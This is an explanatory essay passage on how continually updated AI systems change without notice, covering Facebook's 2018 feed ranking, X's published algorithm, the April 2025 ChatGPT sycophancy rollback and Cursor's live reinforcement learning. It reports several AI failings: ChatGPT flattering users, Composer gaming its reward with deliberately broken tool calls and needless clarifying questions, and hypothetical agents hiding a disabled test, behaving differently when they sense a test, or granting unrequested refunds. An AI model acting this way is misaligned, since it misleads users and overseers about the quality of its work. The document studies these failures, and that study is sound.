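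So at six in the evening, a feed may depend on embeddings that are a few minutes old and other weights from the night before. A single version number can't describe that mixture. Monolith backs up the state of its training machines only once a day. A reviewer couldn't reconstruct the exact model that ranked a particular post at three in the afternoon from those backups alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that companies should update the serving model as often as they can, but their test on public data showed little further gain from updating more than once an hour. They used a week of advertising records and measured how often a model ranked an ad that someone had clicked above one that nobody had. A model that stopped learning after five days scored about 79.4%. Updating it every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%. In a live test on one of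 ByteDance's advertising models, continual training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each day of a week, but that test didn't compare different intervals. If the public result holds elsewhere, a company could slow down to hourly updates with little loss of accuracy, although an hour is still very short for a human review.

Engineering papers from the past year suggest that such fast updating is now ordinary. *CS3* (2026) calls it widely adopted and reports that new behaviour usually reaches the serving model within an hour, often in about 30 minutes. In the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the median delay is 45 minutes, mostly because the system waits 15 minutes to see what else the user does and sends out a new model every 10 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes continual training in the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, which serves more than 400 million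 people a day. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the general industry pattern as training on stored data, then on a live data stream.

The main obstacle to faster updates seems to be moving the data. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) estimates that copying a 200-terabyte model over a common type of network takes more than four hours, and that sending only selected changes still takes over 14 minutes. But *Memory Layer* (2026) reports cutting the time it takes to move new embeddings from training to serving, from about five minutes to about 20 seconds.

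### When the company changes the goal

Retraining changes a recommender's predictions, such as how likely a person is to like or comment on a post. The company decides how much each of those actions is worth. A typical system multiplies each predicted probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Retraining may change the probabilities every few minutes. People decide when to change the weights, and one such change can reorder everyone's feed at once.

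Facebook made such a decision in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with posts from friends and family instead of those from businesses, brands and media. According to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), he cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that the company also acted because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually leave.

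Facebook measured success in points for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points for the relationship between the people involved. Suppose a holiday photo would get 100 likes and two significant comments, while a provocative post would get 20 likes and ten significant comments. Ranked by likes alone, the photo comes first, with 100 to the post's 20. Under the points system, before multipliers, the provocative post comes first, with 320 points to the photo's 160, even though people's behavior hasn't changed.

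The change had some of the effects Facebook had hoped for. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But staff soon discovered that the change was also rewarding outrage.

| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | In Facebook's surveys, many users say their feeds have got worse | About 6 |
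| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive complains that divisive posts do best | About 9 |
| April 2019 | An internal report describes political parties turning more negative | 15 |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stops favouring posts likely to spread through chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics | About 27 |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the internal findings | 44 |

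Facebook's staff had a warning after about six months. The public learned what they had found three years after that, from a newspaper. Better monitoring would have done little to shorten that part of the lag. The delay in fixing the problem was also partly a choice. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader fix but wouldn't launch it if it substantially reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase.

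Publishers and political parties learned much sooner than ordinary users, because they could see which of their posts did well. One BuzzFeed post about the failings of white people drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. So the people who best understood the new ranking also had the most to gain from exploiting it. A recommender that retrains continually would also train on their angrier posts, so a change of goal can keep altering its predictions long after it takes effect.

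The documents don't show how much of the anger Facebook caused. BuzzFeed wanted its traffic back, and a political party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15-month period it covers began before the new ranking and after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. That may well be true, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower: that the new ranking favoured divisive posts.

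### What users believe about their feeds

Many Facebook users may not have known there was a ranking that could change. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook at least daily. Of these, 25 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered their feeds. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Participants also often thought that friends had chosen to exclude them when Facebook was hiding the friends' posts.

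Of the 15 who did know about the filter, 12 had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others, and 3 had heard about it from other people or the news.

The researchers then showed each participant all their friends' posts next to the ones Facebook had let through. Those who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and angry at first. Participants were most upset to find that posts from close friends and family were missing. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with their feeds' content. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before the study, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it.

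A small study from 2015 can't show how many people are unaware of filtering today, and the share is probably much lower now. But people who know that a filter exists may still not know what it does. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in which teenagers put brand names in their posts because they believed Facebook would rank them higher. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers were posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because other people liked them. Both groups acted on theories they had no good way to test from their feeds.

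Such theories can persist after a company announces a change. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that the talk of healthier feeds in 2018 was cover for reducing the spread of conservative content. He said he had noticed political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, months before the announcement. Traffic figures for the first half of 2018 are inconclusive. The conservative site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic and ABC News only 12%, which seems to fit his theory, but Topix, known for local community forums, lost 53%.

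A fault in a recommender can also look like a deliberate change. In spring 2026, users of X, formerly Twitter, complained that their feeds were full of politics and posts designed to provoke. In July, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that the company had fixed a problem in its recommender that may have flooded feeds with posts from outside the accounts people followed. Users who had blamed a deliberate change may have been seeing the effects of a bug, at least in part.

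### Notices, published code and EU rules

Google tells website owners about its larger search ranking updates on a public dashboard, which lists the dates when each update began and finished rolling out. The entries give little detail about what changed, and Google doesn't announce every smaller update. But if a site loses visitors, its owner can check whether an update was under way that week before rewriting pages that may have nothing wrong with them.

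X promised far more in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, said the company would publish all the code used to recommend posts and advertisements within seven days, and would repeat this every four weeks with notes explaining what had changed, as Social Media Today reported. The code came out later that month. But four months after the promise, BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* found that X hadn't updated it and had left out the weights. The next release notes, in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), are dated May 15, by which time X had delivered one of the four updates due.

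X did better from August, when it published the weights along with much more of the code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that this made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. X also began testing a tool that lets people download any labels it has put on their accounts or posts, including labels that limit who sees them. By autumn, updates were coming more often than Musk had promised. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December commentary by a user called Mick, describes changes made on November 19 and 24 and a new release that touched 211 files and added 15,000 lines.

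Few users could read all that, and Mick reads it with Claude's help. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, has suggested that people give a language model the code and their account data and ask what affects their posts, according to Social Media Today. So to keep up with one AI system, users may have to rely on another to explain it.

Even a careful reader can't be sure that X runs the code it publishes. Mick found that posts labelled as fishing for replies should no longer earn points for the replies they get, but one of the switches controlling this was missing from the public code, so he could only guess that the rule was in force. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish the company's entire code and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched it. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* notes that unnamed academics saw the ranking code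 before its release in August, but reading the code is a much weaker check than comparing it with the live system.

Musk also announces some changes himself. In October he said that X was developing models to better predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on people's feeds uncertain. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was glad that it didn't seem to count how long people paused on a post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he warned that rewarding pauses amplifies trashy posts that people can't help looking at. Finishing a long article is probably a better sign of interest than pausing, so the effect on feeds will depend heavily on how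 X combines the two.

In the EU, platforms have legal duties of this kind. The Digital Services Act requires them to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. They must also tell users about significant changes to those terms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. (The EU's AI Act is a separate law.)

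A change like Facebook's in 2018 would be a strong candidate for such an assessment, but it's doubtful that an assessment would have predicted the outcome. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire, and the first clear warning came from surveys after the change. The yearly assessment might have been more useful, because by January 2019 the company had the surveys and BuzzFeed's complaint. The rule suits continual retraining less well, since no single ten-minute update is likely to be critical, even if a year of updates produces a very different feed.

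### What the code leaves out

The 2023 release contained little of what determines a feed. Twitter published code for training its models but withheld the trained models and the data, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. The weights were in a separate file because the company adjusted them often. Social Media Today later wrote that Twitter never updated the 2023 code, but Narayanan saw the file of weights change soon after the release. The researcher Sol Messing, quoted in CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, said that people would need the data and the models' features and parameters to really understand the algorithm.

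X's 2026 releases fill some of these gaps by including the weights and letting outsiders run some of the ranking system. But the company now relies more on a learned model. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X says it removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb. The researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that this makes the newer code less transparent than it looks. He says earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. If a learned model had such a preference, a person reading the code wouldn't see it.

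The weights are still worth reading. The engineering blog Machine Learning At Scale found that the code released in May still adds up 22 weighted actions, so people at X still decide what counts. Mick's record of one weight shows how often they revise it. That weight, which applies to the chance that a person will press "not interested" or otherwise not care for a post, went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes each made it exactly 10% more negative, which suggests deliberate tuning.

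However, a small change in the model's predictions can matter more than all those revisions together. Suppose a post's score depends only on likes, with a weight of 0.708, and on "not interested", and the model gives the post a 10% chance of a like.

| | Weight for "not interested" | Predicted chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.028 |
| December | −55.72 | 0.1% | 0.015 |
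| December, after retraining | −55.72 | 0.2% | −0.041 |

Four months of changes to the weight, which anyone can look up, roughly halve the score. Retraining then raises one prediction from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, which turns the score negative without any change to the published code or weights. If X retrains as often as the companies described earlier, this could happen within an hour. Retraining that often would also soon outdate any copy of the model that X publishes for people to run.

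A post's score also doesn't directly determine how many people see it. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan points out that the effect on those posts' reach could be smaller or larger than that, because it depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by running an experiment with and without the boost.

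An overseer outside the company would therefore learn more from the results of such experiments, or from regular comparisons of what the recommender shows with what it leaves out, than from the code. Eslami and colleagues made such comparisons for their participants, but they depended on Facebook giving outside software access to friends' posts. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter, around the time it published its code, had essentially shut down what little outside research its data access still allowed.

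## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within a week because it had made the chatbot flatter users. The update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already updated several times under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. A user can't easily spot it in her own conversations. If a chatbot calls her business plan excellent, she can't tell from that answer whether the plan is good or the chatbot has changed.

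OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored users' feedback and its own measurements over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) had already reported on Saturday that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people.

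Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was the quickest way to reduce the flattery, but training had built it into the model's weights, and Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that instructions couldn't simply switch it off. On Monday, OpenAI began rolling back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

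| Date in 2025 | What users got under the name GPT-4o | What OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|
| April 24–25 | The new version, as it reached more people | A short release note on the 25th |
| Night of April 27 | The new version with a changed system prompt | By the 28th, Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
| April 28–29 | The previous version, as the rollback reached more people | A note on the 29th about the rollback |
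| May 2 | The previous version | A full account |

OpenAI detected the problem in about three days, which is fast compared with the other cases so far. But it gave users the full explanation three days after the rollback ended, so, as with Claude Code, the explanation described a version they no longer had. The note users got at the start, Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would guide conversations towards productive outcomes. It gave them no reason to watch for a more agreeable chatbot.

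### How separate improvements could add up to flattery

OpenAI trains an update like this in two stages. First the model learns from examples of ideal responses. Then it answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model.

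The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 6 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 2.5 points towards flattery. The candid answer is ahead by 3.5 points after one change and by 1 point after two. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 1.5 points, and training begins to favour it. A developer who tested each change separately would see the candid answer score higher every time.

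This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, or how much more sycophantic the model became. The company had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Ratings are at least an obvious suspect, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. (Some coding agents now learn from their users' feedback every few hours, which gives a developer much less time to notice such an effect.)

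### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, but none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. But the company had not turned the rule or the research into a test that a new version had to pass.

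The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, and sycophancy mostly harms people who ask in good faith. OpenAI was also working on tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block particular launches.

OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones, so it should have received good ratings whether or not its answers had become more useful. The test would have been better evidence if it had relied on something the training hadn't rewarded, such as whether people later regretted taking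 the model's advice, though that is much harder to measure and takes longer.

### Testers who thought the model felt slightly off

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk at length with each new model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

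In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake. Testers can notice things that no metric was designed to measure. Unlike the people who failed to spot changes in the face-recognition experiment, these testers also knew they had a new version and how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

Still, the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If, for example, only one in three of the updates they doubt is bad, a company that always followed their advice would delay two good updates for every bad one it stopped. A tester who reports only that something feels off also doesn't tell the developer what to fix.

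It would be sensible to turn such a warning into a test before deciding whether to release an update. The testers could have written 100 messages in which the user was wrong or planned something foolish, and compared how often each version went along with the user. If the old model had done so 10 times and the new one 25 times, the difference would have been unlikely to be due to chance. The test would probably have delayed the update by days. But someone has to suspect flattery before they can test for it, and the testers' complaints about tone in April 2025 only loosely suggested it.

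OpenAI promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes invite users to try a version before its general release.

### What a model's name guarantees

A company whose product used a dated version of GPT-4o would have avoided the episode. Outside developers reach OpenAI's models through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and they choose a model by name. Some names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. These names refer to pinned versions, which developers can keep using while OpenAI releases newer ones.

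Other model names point to whichever version is newest. From August 2024, OpenAI offered the model behind ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest and described it as "continuously updated", according to Digital Trends. In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, Willison (2025) wrote that building software on this name was risky because the model behind it tended to change without warning. The name still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model when the April update came out.

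Its successor is called chat-latest. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced this name on May 5, 2026, and had moved it to a newer model five times by November 24. The first two moves stayed within GPT-5.5, but later ones switched developers to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6 without any change in their code. OpenAI recorded each move in nearly the same words and didn't describe how the new model differed. It recommends that developers use other model names in products that people depend on.

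A third kind of name contains neither a date nor "latest", but the version it refers to can still change. In January 2026, OpenAI switched gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from its October version to its December one. The changelog entry also gave the older version's dated name, so developers who preferred that version could return to it. But a developer who never read the changelog might not have known that the model had changed.

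Pinning a version protects a customer only until she switches to another. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of part of OpenAI's API reference, says that the same messages can work differently in two dated versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore doesn't promise compatibility as Bansal and colleagues define it. It advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests.

### When the pinned version retires

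OpenAI eventually retires pinned versions. It promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. For example, on June 11, 2026, it announced that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would shut down on December 11, which gave customers at most 16 months with that version.

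Six months should be enough even for a company like Tursio, whose first move to a new model took a couple of months, but two weeks would be too short. OpenAI also doesn't always seem to meet its own minimum. In October 2026, it gave customers three months' notice that it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although these look like generally available models. It gave no reason for the shorter notice.

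A team that waits until the shutdown also has to learn many changes at once. The oldest of those GPT-4o versions dates from August 2024, and OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, so the switch covers more than two years of changes. A team that moved with every release would have had smaller changes to learn, but many more of them. Pinning lets a team choose when to relearn the model and run the old and new models side by side before switching.

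People who use ChatGPT itself have less control. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* gave a general rule that a model stays available for 90 days after its successor comes out. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 that month, old conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.5. The rule doesn't cover updates made under an existing model name, like the one in April 2025.

Anthropic also gives its API models fixed names. In its 2025 documentation, it promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, much less than OpenAI's six months. Google has offered both stable names and names that it can reassign to newer models. When it introduced gemini-flash-latest in September 2025, it promised to email developers two weeks before changing the model behind that name, which would give them time to run their tests. OpenAI's changelog entries for chat-latest appear on the day of the change.

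Even a model name that includes a date may not always refer to the same version. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the March preview's name to it. Google announced the redirection and told developers they didn't need to do anything to get the better model. But developers who wanted to keep using the March version could no longer get it by requesting it by name.

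### Changes behind an unchanged name

A developer can also change the system prompt or the *serving software*, which runs the model and delivers its answers, without changing the model's name.

Changes to a deployed system are often harmless. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API without changing its weights. But on September 25, it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and Luna worse at understanding images since their release three days earlier. OpenAI named the affected models and the kind of input, and told customers who used images to rerun their tests. When it reported a similar but smaller bug in GPT-5.4 that March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything.

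Anthropic took much longer to find faults in Claude in the summer of 2025. Users began to complain in August that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, but the cause was three separate bugs in the systems that ran the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had missed the problems for too long.

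Anthropic reported on September 12 in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It closed the incident on September 17 with a technical account. Users had spent about a month with a system that was sometimes worse, without knowing whether the model was at fault, their prompts were at fault or they were imagining the change. Pinning a model version would not have protected them, because the bugs affected how Anthropic ran the models, regardless of which version a customer had chosen.

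The Claude Code incident of spring 2026 differed in this respect because it didn't affect the API. It also shows that a prompt can pass its developer's tests and still do harm. The instruction to keep answers short limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since made promises similar to those OpenAI made a year earlier. It says it will run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable.

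### Did OpenAI keep its promise about release notes?

In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seemed subtle, and to explain their known limitations. This would be a real change. In August 2024, it had announced an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer but said it couldn't describe exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. (Tools for comparing versions automatically have since made this easier.)

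The notes since then suggest that OpenAI has mostly kept the first half of the promise and seldom the second.

| Change | When the notes first mention it | Drawbacks described |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of o4-mini, about June 1, 2025 | June 6, when OpenAI withdrew it | A rise in flagged content |
| More natural voice, June 7, 2025 | At release | Uneven sound, and stray noises resembling ads or music |
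| Shorter thinking time in GPT-5.2, January 10, 2026 | February 4 | One setting cut by mistake |
| New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, January 22, 2026 | At release | None |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 28, 2026 | At release | Loss of an editing feature |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 24, 2026 | At release | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 6, 2026 | At release | None |

The o4-mini update came about a month after the promise and was meant to improve the length of answers. OpenAI's monitoring tools worked well, catching the problem in less than a week. But the release notes have no entry for the update's release, so a person who relied on them would have learned of the new version only when OpenAI withdrew it.

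The change to thinking time is the clearest failure. People who use ChatGPT's reasoning models can choose how long the model works on a question. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the settings for GPT-5.2 because it had found that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened a third, Extended, by accident. It restored Extended on February 4, and the entry describing these changes is dated the same day. For 25 days, people who had learned to use Extended for difficult work got less reasoning than before, although the names of the model and the setting were the same.

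The voice update is the best example of what OpenAI promised, because it came with a section on known limitations that users could check against what they heard. The 2026 updates to ChatGPT's text models came with nothing similar. From January to October, the company described at least eight updates to existing models, not counting the change to thinking time, and none of the entries mentions a kind of question on which the new version does worse. The drawbacks they mention are mostly missing features or limits on who can use the model. Newer models often get questions wrong that older ones got right, so it is unlikely that all eight updates were better at everything. OpenAI publishes longer safety documents for major launches, but its promise also covered smaller updates.

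The June 24 entry, for instance, describes a model that follows complicated instructions more reliably, adapts when users push back and gives better shopping advice. Users can learn from this what OpenAI was trying to improve, but not where to be more careful. Adapting when users push back could also become giving in to them, and after April 2025 a sentence on how OpenAI had tested for that would have been useful.

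Users also have to check two sets of release notes, because OpenAI keeps separate notes for models and for ChatGPT, and neither is complete. The updates of June 24 and August 6 appear in the ChatGPT notes but were missing from the model notes in late August. An update to GPT-6 on October 29 appears in the model notes, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, but was missing from the ChatGPT notes the next day.

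That October update made answers more concise and reduced "overly flattering language". It went to ChatGPT users who were on the free plan, on the cheaper Go plan or not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when subscribers reach their limit, not their main model. OpenAI published no figure for how often either model flattered people, so subscribers can't tell whether their main model never had the problem or still has it.

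## Coding agents that learn from live use

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on users' ratings, but the update was a single release that the company could date and withdraw. A coding tool can now learn from its users and change within hours. The main example is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it became Grok Build at the end of November 2026. The events below happened under the old name.

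Cursor first trained this way with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

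0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by speaking up only when p is above 25%.

As with ChatGPT, training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, but the mathematics holds only for suggestions from the version being trained. Once the weights change, the old data no longer fit, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. A developer who trains a model this way therefore has a technical reason to change it often, regardless of the effect on users' mental models.

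The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and would have rejected most of the suggestions the model no longer made. A programmer can read a short suggestion before accepting it, so she doesn't need an accurate understanding of Tab to use it safely. Misunderstanding Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is riskier because it can read files, run commands and edit code before she looks at the result.

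### A new version every five hours

Cursor described the same approach for Composer in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and records how they respond to its work.
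2. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version on sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

Training on live use means Cursor doesn't have to simulate its users. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. But live training can't replace simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, points out that a bad model would get no feedback because people won't use it.

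Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad with what the model produced, but Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. It did publish results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Cursor gave no starting levels for these measures. If one request in five had drawn a dissatisfied reply and the 3.13% is a relative change, the new rate would be about 19.4%, or one fewer dissatisfied reply in every 160 requests. No single programmer would notice a change that small in either direction, and a series of small declines in quality in one kind of work could add up while the averages improved.

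The first two measures may also be poor evidence that the model got better. Daily Dose of Data Science gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of what the reward measures. If that's right, Cursor tested the model on what it had trained the model to do, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up ratings. Keeping an edit is at least a stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to work with the code afterward.

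### Two shortcuts that earned reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high training reward by a route the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests through which the model reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty.

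Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a broken call leaves the total unchanged. With these invented numbers, breaking the call scores better whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad outcomes.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer could always gain by asking more questions, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the change because it was monitoring the edit rate, and then altered the reward.

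Both shortcuts score zero, as Tab does when it shows nothing, and zero is better than a probable loss. Cursor wanted Tab to behave this way, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer using Composer has asked for the work and is waiting for it.

The second shortcut would be very hard to recognize from a few conversations, because asking a question before a risky edit looks like good judgement and often is. A programmer who got more questions than usual might decide that her requests had been too vague and start writing longer ones. Cursor could see the pattern only because someone there had chosen to track the relevant total, whereas nobody at OpenAI had been tracking flattery.

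### Whether users would expose such behaviour

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that games its reward simply posts a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. Cassano's experience gives some support to this. He says models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks they don't use in production. (The same ability could make the tests before each release less informative, if those run in simulated environments too.)

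The argument works for faults that annoy people quickly, probably including broken tool calls. It also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In both of their cases, the reward didn't. They credit monitoring with catching the second case and mention no user complaint in either.

Some changes would please users, at least for a while. An agent might report that a job is finished without mentioning that it switched off a failing test, or praise a poor design, as the sycophantic ChatGPT did. Other faults appear too late, since Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Until then the edit stays in the code and counts as a success under Cursor's first measure.

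A change can also please the user at someone else's expense. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns refunds go with good feedback and begins offering them to people who haven't asked. Customers won't report this, and the company paying for the refunds would object but doesn't give the ratings.

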